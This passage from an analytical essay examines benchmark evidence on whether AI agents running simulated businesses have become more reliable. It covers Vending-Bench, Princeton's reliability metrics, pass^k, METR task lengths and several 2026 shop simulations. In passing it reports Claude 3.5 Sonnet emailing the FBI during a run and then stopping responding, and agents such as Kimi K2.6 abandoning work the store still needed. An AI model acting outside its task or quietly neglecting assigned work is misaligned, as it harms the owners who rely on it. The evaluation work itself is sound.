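A more serious problem is that the table leaves out models with bad worst runs. The leaderboard ranks entries by their minimum, and its ten visible entries are the eight models above, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is last with $476, so a newer model with a lower minimum would not appear, however high its average.

At least one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, is missing for this reason. It came out on the same day as Claude Opus 4, and Labenz and his guests say on the podcast that it averaged $968 with a minimum of $444, both lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures. Diakov reports in a news item that Andon Labs also tested three open-source models, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b. If Andon Labs ranked them on the same leaderboard, their absence from the top ten means that each had at least one run that ended at $476 or less.

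The table can support the claim that the best newer models have much better worst runs than the best model of early 2025, but not that newer models in general do, because the ranking selects for good worst runs. Still, luck and selection together don't explain the top of the table well. To match Gemini 3 Pro, a model no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have needed five runs in a row that all beat the average of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful runs.

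Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception. Its minimum was lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ($444 against $476), yet Petersson counts it as evidence that models have become more reliable. He doesn't remember it doing anything like contacting the FBI in any run. He says it was less likely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do something "really, really, really bad", although it was worse at making money. If he is right, Claude Sonnet 4's worst run was a poor result and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was a collapse, so ranking the two models by their minimums puts them in the wrong order.

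Another difficulty is that Kimi K2 Thinking's score depended on which API Andon Labs used, an API being the service that passes text between the harness and the model. Andon Labs first ran the model through another company's API, then repeated the test through the developer's own after a suggestion that tool calls would work better there. According to Diakov, the model's net worth curve rose above the human's in the second test, whereas in the first it had stayed close to those of the other open-source models.

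Faulty tool calls also ruined o3-mini's worst run in the first tests. Some of the improvement since then may therefore come from more consistent formatting of tool calls, or from better connections between models and tools, rather than from better judgement about the business. An owner would benefit either way, but a model that no longer makes formatting errors could still misread a delivery date and close the shop.

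This comparison is harder for models released after November 2025. Vending-Bench 2 replaced the original, and its single headline score, according to Epoch AI, is the average bank balance over five runs. A model's place on the new leaderboard therefore no longer depends on its worst run.

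## The case that average scores have risen faster than reliability

The best models' worst runs improved on Vending-Bench, but Princeton University researchers found that on shorter tasks, reliability had risen much less than accuracy. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku, came out in March 2024, and the newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April and May 2026. Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on one benchmark and almost not at all on the other.

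The benchmark with moderate gains was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds in a database, and passes if the database ends up in the right state. The other benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions, each with one short correct answer. Answering them takes web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier on τ-bench because the agent has fewer ways to do a task.

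The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24. Dropping the faulty tasks made the agents look noticeably better at judging their own work, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Each attempt could last up to five minutes on τ-bench and ten on GAIA, so the study can't directly show how an agent would behave after months of running a shop. But each model repeats many different tasks, which makes it easier than in Vending-Bench to separate bad luck from tasks the model can't do.

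### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate is not enough to certify a system. They split reliability into four dimensions and used twelve metrics to score each dimension from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What a high score means | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs have the same result, similar actions and similar costs | Five runs of each task |
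| Robustness | Accuracy holds up when conditions change | Reworded instructions, reformatted data, and faults in about a fifth of tool calls |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence matches its success | Asking the agent for a score from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | The agent breaks few rules, and the breaches are mild | GPT-4o read the transcripts and judged them |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because serious violations are rare, so an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have only a slightly lower average. They report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a violation of a hard constraint.

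This avoids hiding safety behind good scores on other things, but the safety score is still an average:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of the worst violation in those runs)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its runs. If the first agent were deleting databases and the second were skipping a minor formality, an owner would prefer the second.

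### What did improve

Rule-breaking fell a lot, and agents became much better at estimating their own success. The figures below come from three model pages on the study's online dashboard: Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. "Clean" refers to the 26 checked tasks.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
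|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Runs without a violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate. Haiku's confidence was off by 67 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.5's by 11. Nearly two thirds of Haiku's runs broke a rule, compared with about one in sixteen of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, though, which is somewhat above medium. Across all the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which can easily lose a shop money.

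About five sixths of the increase in overall reliability from Haiku to GPT-5.5 came from predictability. Robustness could add little because Haiku already scored 0.98 on it. The robustness metric divides an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy, so an agent that does badly in both can still get a perfect score. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and was already near its ceiling in 2024, so some of the apparent stagnation comes from how Rabanser and colleagues built the score. They acknowledge that two of the three robustness tests, tool faults and reformatted data, were too easy for most models. The third, reworded instructions, still separated the models, especially on GAIA.

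Better calibration is also of limited use to an absent owner. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks will fail. Rabanser and colleagues separately measure how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, which they call discrimination. An agent needs this ability to know when to call the owner. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

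The overall reliability score is a poor guide to choosing an agent. In Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, an agent that answered only 25.7% of the questions correctly has an overall reliability of 0.82. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly, but its reliability on GAIA is lower, at 0.79, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

### A score that rewards steady failure

Outcome consistency comes closest to measuring what happens when an agent starts the same job again. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, the variance of its results is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, at 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by that maximum and subtract the result from 1:

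1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

They then average this over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1 for it, and so does an agent that always fails.

Suppose a new model raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 50%. Outcome consistency falls from (2 × 0.2 − 1)² = 0.36 to 0, the lowest possible value, even though the new model is much better at the task. If the next model succeeds 80% of the time, outcome consistency returns to 0.36.

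Rabanser and colleagues designed the formula this way because they wanted a measure that doesn't just repeat accuracy. Two agents might both succeed in 60% of their runs. If the first always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks, its owners can give it those tasks and do the rest themselves. The second has a 60% chance of success at every task, so its owners have to check all of its work.

Weak agents often have high consistency scores for the same reason. Haiku's 0.76 mostly reflects tasks that it failed every time. The least accurate agent on GAIA, at 12.9%, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, tied for the highest in the table. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

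If a run without a collapse counts as a success, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which failed within days in four of its five Vending-Bench runs, would score 0.36 under the formula. A model that collapsed in one of five runs would get the same score. Among models that collapse in less than half of their runs, the score does rise as collapses become rarer, from 0.04 at a collapse rate of 40% to 0.36 at 20% and 0.92 at 2%. But an owner needs an estimate of a model's collapse rate to know that it is in that group, and the score adds nothing to that estimate.

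Agents also tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. This inconsistency may matter more for a shop, because most of the early Vending-Bench collapses started when an agent tried to load the machine too early.

### The same runs, counted with pass^k

Whether reliability has lagged depends heavily on the measure. Another common measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If the agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Pass@k usually means the probability of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises as k grows, while pass^k falls.

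Khanal and colleagues cite a result from the original τ-bench paper, in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt but only 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for the model and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 2%. It was much higher because GPT-4o could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

The dashboard figures for the airline tasks can be converted to pass^k, but for these three models they appear to come from three runs per task, not the five that Rabanser and colleagues describe. Accuracies of 20.5%, 60.3% and 79.5% correspond to 16, 47 and 62 successes out of 78, which is 26 tasks times three runs. The consistency scores also fit three runs, and they imply that Haiku had both successes and failures on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five.

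The gap in outcome consistency between a model from early 2024 and one from 2026 would then be due to two tasks, which is far too few to establish whether consistency improved. The comparison is otherwise fair, because Haiku succeeded exactly as often as GPT-5.5 failed and the formula treats success and failure alike.

With 62 successes and five mixed tasks, GPT-5.5 must have succeeded every time on 18 or 19 tasks. Haiku can have done so on at most three. Haiku's pass^3 was therefore at most 12%, and GPT-5.5's was at least 69%. By this measure, reliability rose about as much as accuracy did.

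An owner would usually care more about pass^k, because an agent that reliably fails is useless. But pass^k rises whenever accuracy does, so it can't show whether a model has become steadier than its skill alone would explain. The Princeton finding concerns reliability after adjusting for accuracy. That adjustment makes sense when failure means a wrong answer, but an owner who fears a collapse has no reason to remove the collapse rate from the measure.

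### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability needs no separate measure because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy is trivially consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will stay that way as researchers keep making benchmarks harder. Until then, two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Developers can find and fix a weakness that shows up on the same tasks every time, but not one that appears on different tasks from run to run.

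This is a good reply for accuracy, but the objection is stronger for collapses, since a model doesn't have to run a shop perfectly to keep it running. An agent could set mediocre prices and still almost never collapse. Improvements in capability may therefore be enough to prevent collapses much earlier than they are enough to make models reliably accurate on hard questions.

Predictable failure is also less appealing to an owner who runs many shops on the same model, because one weakness could close them all before developers fix it.

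### From five-minute tasks to two-hour tasks

A model that seems reliable on five-minute tasks could still be unreliable on long ones. Khanal and colleagues tested this in March and April 2026 with ten open-source models and 396 tasks. They sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours, and by type (software engineering, web research and document processing). Each model attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed attempts.

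Agents received partial credit for the subtasks they completed, because few fully complete the longest tasks. The average score on software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but on document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so length alone can't explain the drop in software scores. The longest software tasks involved changing several interacting components, which probably made them harder than their time estimates reflect. Running a shop could resemble either type of work, since much of it is routine record-keeping but an early mistake can affect everything after it.

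Some models also moved several places in the ranking between medium and very long tasks, so a short test may not identify the best model for a long job.

For each model, Khanal and colleagues measured how much success rates varied between tasks, then divided the variance on long tasks by the variance on short ones. The ratio was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle group, which seems to support the idea that stronger models are less dependable. However, the ratio doesn't measure variation between repeated runs of the same task, and a strong model will tend to have a high ratio simply because it does so well on the short tasks.

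For example, suppose each model either always solves a given task or never does. A strong model that solves 95% of short tasks and 60% of long ones has a variance of 0.0475 on the short tasks and 0.24 on the long ones, a ratio of about 5. A weaker model that solves 50% and 30% has a ratio of 0.84. The strong model has the higher ratio even though it is better at both lengths and both models behave the same way on every run. Khanal and colleagues themselves interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability rather than instability.

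Khanal and colleagues' figures on meltdowns relate more directly to collapse. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19% of attempts. The researchers think this is because strong models try more ambitious plans with more steps.

That explanation is plausible, but some of the detected meltdowns could also be false alarms. An agent that moves on to a more complicated part of its plan will start using a wider range of tools, which could set off the entropy-based detector. Khanal and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing thresholds to match attempts that people had labelled by hand in a pilot study, but they did not rule it out. An agent can also recover from a meltdown, so the 19% is not a collapse rate.

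For each of the ten models, giving the agent an extra memory system either lowered its partial-credit score on long tasks or left it unchanged. This fits the Vending-Bench results, where agents with note-taking tools still collapsed.

### How capable agents drift off course

The same model often succeeds at a task on one run and fails at it on another. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 attempts at Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and software tasks that take about 20 rounds of tool use on average. The attempts came from 22 models, with three runs per task for each model.

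| Result of the three runs | Combinations of model and task |
|---|---|
| All succeeded | 286 (12.5%) |
| Some succeeded, some failed | 515 (22.5%) |
| All failed | 1,485 (65.0%) |

The models succeeded at least once in three attempts on 35% of all combinations (pass@3), but succeeded all three times on only 12.5% (pass^3). Of the 801 combinations with at least one success, 36% had three. These models came out in 2025 or earlier, and the best completed 38.6% of its attempts, so newer models may have a smaller gap between pass@3 and pass^3.

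Lee used the 515 mixed combinations to look for what separated successful runs from failed ones. For each task, he listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one he was testing. He then scored how closely each run matched this list by dividing the number of tools in both the run and the list by the number in at least one of them. If the list has four tools and an agent uses three of them plus one other, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

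Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model at the same task. The two showed no clear difference in the first half of a run, but the gap was statistically significant three quarters of the way through and larger by the end. Using one tool from outside the set also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it, more than double the usual rate. Lee concludes that small random deviations build up and cause the failure.

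Unusual tool calls are associated with failed runs, but the data don't establish that they cause the failures. The same pattern would appear if something else went wrong first and the agent then tried unusual tools to recover. Random sampling may well decide which runs go wrong, as Lee argues, even if the choice of tools doesn't make them fail. The difference between failed and successful runs appears late, which fits this explanation equally well, since Wang and colleagues found that the first fault usually came long before the visible failure. Unusual calls may also come in a row simply because an agent that opens an unusual program often needs several steps to use it.

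A warning sign can be useful even if it doesn't cause the failure. Lee compares runs with other models' successful runs, and estimates that restarting the worst-matching third at the three-quarter mark would raise that group's success rate by 8.8 percentage points. But an agent that has spent nine months dealing with a shop's suppliers can't simply start again, and nobody has a set of successful runs by other models to compare it with.

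Lee and Khanal et al. both found a gap between average success and dependable success, but neither compared older models with newer ones, so their results don't show whether the gap is growing.

### Success half the time and four times in five

METR's estimates do allow a comparison over time, because they give each model's task length at 80% success as well as at 50%.

| | 50% success | 80% success | 80% length ÷ 50% length |
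|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Between these two models, both from 2025, the 50% length grew almost fivefold, while the 80% length didn't quite double. If the hazard were constant, every model's 80% length would be 0.32 times its 50% length, and Opus 4.5 would have reached 80% success on tasks of about an hour and a half. Anyone who looked only at the 50% length would have greatly overestimated how much longer a task they could delegate with reasonable confidence.

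Both pairs come from METR's original set of tasks. METR moved to a revised set in January 2026 and re-estimated the 50% length for Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, so figures from the two sets don't belong in the same trend.

The 80% length was longer for Opus 4.5 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the falling ratio doesn't mean that newer models became less reliable at any given length. The ratio fell because Opus 4.5 gained even more on long tasks.

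METR fits its curve to many different tasks, and a model's repeated runs on the same task usually have the same result, so the other 20% of attempts can't be assumed to fail at random. Much of the gap between the two lengths must therefore come from differences in how hard tasks of similar length are for the model. An agent that can do some four-hour tasks but not certain half-hour ones would produce a low ratio even if its results never varied from run to run. The 80% length also reflects failures of every kind, not only collapses.

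## Collapses in the year-long business simulations of 2026

Models from the middle of 2026, including some of the highest earners, still go bankrupt in simulated businesses. The evidence comes from several 2026 benchmarks that have agents run a business for months and measure how many runs end in bankruptcy or how widely the results vary.

In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran each of 18 models through a simulated year five times. Four models each went bankrupt in at least two runs, but none of the later models from the same four companies did.

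### The same year, five times

An agent in E-Commerce Bench starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online stores through the calendar year 2026. It looks for products to sell, bargains with suppliers by chat, buys stock, sets prices and ships orders. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are frauds that overcharge, deliver too little or send defective goods. The harness deletes the oldest messages as the conversation grows, so the agent can keep up to 20 notes outside the conversation. If the agent's bank balance is negative for ten days in a row, it is bankrupt and the run ends.

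In Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' replies, so one run can go better than another because a supplier happened to be generous. Fan and colleagues removed most of this luck in their simulation. A formula calculates how many customers buy each product from factors such as its price, the season and the store's reputation. A separate program sets every price that a supplier offers or accepts, and a language model only puts it into words. All runs share one seed, a starting value that makes the few random numbers in the sales model follow the same sequence every time. Two agents that took the same actions would therefore end the year with the same amount of money.

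So if one run goes bankrupt and another run of the same model makes a large profit, the agent must have done something different. Fan and colleagues attribute such differences to the agent "rather than to chance". But a language model chooses its words partly at random, and placing a different order in the first week can change everything after it. An owner would want the collapse rate to include this randomness. The simulation also varies slightly between runs, in the wording of suppliers' messages and the delivery times they advertise. The wording could matter because it contains the main clue to some of the frauds.

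Because the market is fixed, all five runs face the same suppliers, storms and sales events. A model that avoids bankruptcy in all five may just have a strategy that suits that simulated year.

### Ten bankruptcies in ninety runs

These are the four models that went bankrupt, each followed by later models from the same company. Amounts are in thousands of yuan, and the standard deviation shows how much the five results varied.

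| | Bankrupt runs | Average final assets | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 258 | 266 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 5 | 259 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 5 | 498 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 5 | 805 | 188 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 702 | 689 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 1,431 | 314 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | 130 | 130 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 5 | 190 | 79 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 4 of 5 | 1.1 | 11 |
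| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0 of 5 | 47 | 28 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 of 5 | 165 | 134 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 0 of 5 | 416 | 111 |

(The main results table in the paper gives GPT-5.5 a standard deviation of 616, but a note to it gives 689 by the usual formula for a sample.)

In four families, only the oldest model went bankrupt. Those four models went bankrupt in 10 of their 20 runs, and the eight later ones in none of their 40. The remaining six entries, from the GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek families, had no bankruptcies either.

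All this happened within about half a year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Qwen3.5 model were available by the beginning of April, when *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reported results for both. Claude Fable 5 followed in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol was out by July.

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 would nearly tie on a leaderboard of averages. If Opus 4.6's two bankrupt runs ended with almost nothing, its other three must have averaged about ¥430,000, compared with Opus 4.7's average of ¥259,000. Opus 4.7 seems to have been worse at making money but better at staying in business, much like Claude Opus 4 compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original Vending-Bench.

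On the same assumption, GPT-5.5's three solvent runs averaged about ¥1.17 million, compared with ¥1.43 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two bankruptcies would therefore account for nearly two thirds of the difference between the models' averages.

Some of these comparisons are less controlled than others. The three Opus models and GPT-5.6 Sol all ran at maximum reasoning effort, the setting for how much text a model may produce while thinking before it acts, but the results don't list a setting for GPT-5.5. The setting can make a large difference. GLM 5.2 averaged ¥301,000 at high effort and only ¥115,000 at maximum. The Gemini comparison also mixes two product lines, Pro and Flash, as does the Qwen comparison, with Plus and Max.

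The Qwen team at Alibaba also has a conflict of interest, because it built the benchmark and ranks its own models on it. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview came fifth overall and first among the models that the team classes as open-weight, which anyone can download. The team discloses that the model is its own and has published the code, so others can repeat the test. The bankruptcy counts leave less room for favouritism than the choice of scoring categories, because the counts follow a fixed rule and a Qwen model has the worst record. Still, the team's own models may be unusually well suited to a task it designed.

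### How the agents ran out of money

Both of GPT-5.5's bankruptcies came on day 17, before any revenue had reached the bank. The agent must pay for stock immediately. After it ships an order, the platform holds the customer's money for nine days, then keeps it in a wallet until the agent withdraws it. An agent that spends everything in the first few days will have an empty bank account for about two weeks, even if its products sell well.

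In one of these runs, the agent spent nearly all of its ¥100,000 in three days. On 3 January, the simulator warned it that its balance no longer covered the day's operating costs of ¥460. A 17-day trial would have caught these two failures, and neither came from losing track after months of work.

Other bankruptcies took longer. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four stores with stock in January, sold too little of it, and went bankrupt in May. The model saved no notes in any of its five runs.

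The agent's bank balance was below zero on 177 mornings, spread across 17 of the 90 runs. On 66 of those mornings, the agent had enough in its wallet to cover the shortfall, so one withdrawal would have fixed it. No tool shows how many days in a row the account has been overdrawn, which makes the danger easier to miss. One Opus 4.6 run survived fifteen overdrawn mornings because they were scattered.

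Fan and colleagues also searched the runs for ten kinds of mistake and found that agents usually went bankrupt through unsold stock. Fraud was expensive but rarely decided the outcome, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most even though 18% of its spending on orders went to fraudulent suppliers. Agents often repeated themselves. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice, and about a third of all catalogue and supplier searches repeated an earlier one.

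Every model made at least five of the ten kinds of mistake, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made all ten. Models that made fewer kinds of mistake didn't end up with more money. Growth slowed after the first quarter and was flat at the end, which is only partial evidence of a decline late in the year.

None of the agents stopped answering the way Claude 3.5 Sonnet did after its emails to the FBI. The benchmark ends a run if the model goes three turns without using a tool, but all 90 runs ended in bankruptcy or on the last day of the year. An agent could still have neglected its stores while skipping day after day, since skipping a day counts as using a tool.

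The two highest earners, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, kept less cash in the bank on average than any of the other twelve models that never went bankrupt. Three models always had more than ¥15,000 in the bank, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Their small reserves make the top two models' survival a little less reassuring, because one bad order could more easily bankrupt them. But an agent that predicts its cash flow well can safely keep a smaller reserve.

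### Collapses without bankruptcy

An agent can also give up while the business still has money. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in a simulated online store for 365 days, three times with each of two harnesses. The store buys a product only after a customer orders it, so unsold stock can't ruin the business. The agent has two chances to act each day.

In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the store could not recover, although there were still useful things it could do. It then did nothing at 355 of its remaining 523 chances to act. The store stayed open. It is hard to say whether the run was a collapse, because Kimi K2.6's runs with that harness were more active on average in the last two months.

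Shi and colleagues measure this kind of neglect by how often an agent used a store tool during its least active 30-day period. The human participants acted at every opportunity all year. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.4% with the simpler harness but 66.1% with the one with its own memory and planning features. Kimi K2.6 scored 10.6% and 17.8%, respectively.

Low activity doesn't prove that an agent has given up, though. Qwen3.7-Max scored only 22.2% for activity with the second harness but had the highest average earnings of any combination. Its earnings were also among the less predictable, with a standard deviation equal to 55% of the average, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the simpler harness.

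Other agents kept working but acted on a false belief. On day 282, a Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty places in its store. It noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrongly believed that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones, and it cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. The Qwen agent recovered, so this mistake does not make its run a collapse. The Claude run is a borderline case because the agent was still managing the store but had almost nothing left to sell.

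E-Commerce Bench has a similar borderline case. In its worst year, Qwen3.7-Max finished with ¥6,290, having lost 94% of its money without going bankrupt.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a simulated cross-border shop. 51% of runs lost money, though a run can lose money without collapsing. Only four models kept at least their starting capital in every run.

A good final balance can be misleading too. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a software company for 500 simulated days and were scored on their final cash. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gradually let its customer numbers fall to zero by day 420 but still finished with over $11 million. Claude Opus 4.8's best run made a profit even though the company lost all its customers around the middle of the simulation. Giving up the customers may have been sensible, because the score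 didn't depend on whether the company could keep trading after day 500, but it would be a bad result for an owner who wanted a lasting business.

### What the headline figures leave out

The headline score of Vending-Bench 2 is an average over five runs, so it doesn't show individual failures. The new version is harder than the original. According to Epoch AI, the agent has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year.

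The ranking no longer includes the worst run, so readers lose a warning that something went badly wrong. The single score also omits how many items the agents sold and how long they kept selling, both of which Andon Labs published for the original. Backlund's remark that newer models always survive the year may be true, but readers can't confirm it from that score.

E-Commerce Bench also includes bankrupt runs in its averages. This is the right way to estimate what an owner would earn over many attempts, and Fan and colleagues report the number of bankruptcies alongside the averages. But GPT-5.5 ranks third out of 18 despite going bankrupt in two of its five runs.

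The benchmark also measures learning by whether an agent gets better prices when it reorders an item from the same supplier. GPT-5.5's two bankrupt agents never placed such a reorder, so its learning score, the third best of all the models, is based only on the three runs that survived.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports its results more selectively. Agents manage a simulated supermarket for 180 days, and most models were tested with up to three harnesses. The main table shows only each model's best valid run, the one where the store stayed open longest. A model that fails in two thirds of its runs has a 70% chance of surviving at least once in three attempts, so it could easily look dependable in such a table.

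Even so, only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept the store open for all 180 days. Kimi K2.6 lasted 130 days, and the other four models lasted 58 to 73. These are each model's longest runs, so every other valid run by those five models must also have ended early. The store starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent, so an agent that sold nothing could have paid the rent for 50 days. Four of the seven models lasted only 8 to 23 days longer than that. Neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished with as much as it started with.

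The selection rule also favours models tested with more harnesses. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with only one to save money, so it had fewer chances to produce a good run than models tested with all three.

CEO-Bench also ranks models by their best run, but it reports much more about the other runs. Its results table lists the number of bankruptcies, and Chen and colleagues publish a cash curve for each run and the agents' full action logs. MerchantBench and YC-Bench also include curves for individual runs, while E-Commerce Bench plots each run's final result. The curves show whether an agent failed suddenly, declined slowly or never got started, which can't be seen from an average or a minimum.

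### Do newer models go bankrupt less often?

CEO-Bench also includes successive models from the same companies, and its results conflict with those of E-Commerce Bench. The agent begins with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients, while competitors keep raising customers' expectations. The run ends as soon as the agent's cash falls below zero. Each model had three runs at maximum reasoning effort, all with the same random seed.

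| | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | 414 | $0.07 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 378 | $2.40 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | 462 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | 401 | $0.03 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | 294 | $11.31 million |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 of 3 | 137 | $0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | 500 | $0.08 million |
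| GLM 5.1 | 3 of 3 | 156 | $0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2 of 3 | 377 | $0.05 million |

The Claude and GPT rows look like the hypothetical model that got better at business without becoming more dependable. From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5, the best result grew almost 180-fold, but each model went bankrupt once. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run made over 300 times as much as GPT-5.5's, but both models went bankrupt twice. GPT-5.6 Sol also went bankrupt earlier, at around day 190, compared with an average of about day 350 for GPT-5.5.

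With only three runs per model, the count could easily stay the same even if a model had improved or declined. The best run is also a poor measure of typical earnings. But these results show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no bankruptcies in E-Commerce Bench, can still bankrupt a company.

The newer Gemini and GLM models improved on their predecessors, but those had failed every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash survived all three runs but lost over 90% of its starting cash even in the best one. Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K2.6 also never went bankrupt but lost most of their money. An agent can avoid bankruptcy by spending very little, which may be easier than building a company that lasts.

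The two benchmarks' results probably differ because CEO-Bench leaves less room for error. It ends a run after a single day below zero, while E-Commerce Bench allows nine. Its task is also harder for these models, none of which earned as much as the $15.76 million made by a simple program with fixed prices and a few rules. A newer model may avoid bankruptcy in one kind of business because it now earns enough to cover its mistakes, but still go bankrupt in a harder one.

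In YC-Bench, agents run a small contracting company for a year. About a third of the jobs come from dishonest clients, who hide how much work is involved so that the agent will almost certainly miss the deadline. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 12 of these jobs and failed all of them, but it never went bankrupt because its other work brought in enough money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out a correct rule for which jobs it had time to do, then accepted four more on the next turn without checking them. It went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

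A model's record in one simulation may therefore be a poor guide to its record in another. Claude Opus 4.6 went bankrupt in none of its three YC-Bench runs but in two of its five E-Commerce Bench runs. Each model's three YC-Bench runs also used different random seeds, so a failure could come partly from an unlucky market. Across all 12 models, 14 of the 36 YC-Bench runs ended in bankruptcy.

Of these benchmarks, only E-Commerce Bench and CEO-Bench report bankruptcy counts for successive models from the same company, so only these two give direct evidence of whether newer models fail less often. YC-Bench, MerchantBench and RetailBench rank models that were available at about the same time, and none includes both a model and its direct successor.

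## Newer models that did worse, and how failures have changed

Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026 and earned far less on Vending-Bench 2 than the model it replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives these final balances, which are presumably averages over the benchmark's usual five runs:

| | Maximum effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

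At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 finished the shopkeeping test with 27% as much money as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Yet Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did better on nearly all other capability tests. On AutomationBench, for example, in which an agent carries out office workflows in a simulated company, the score rose from 9.9% to 15.5%.

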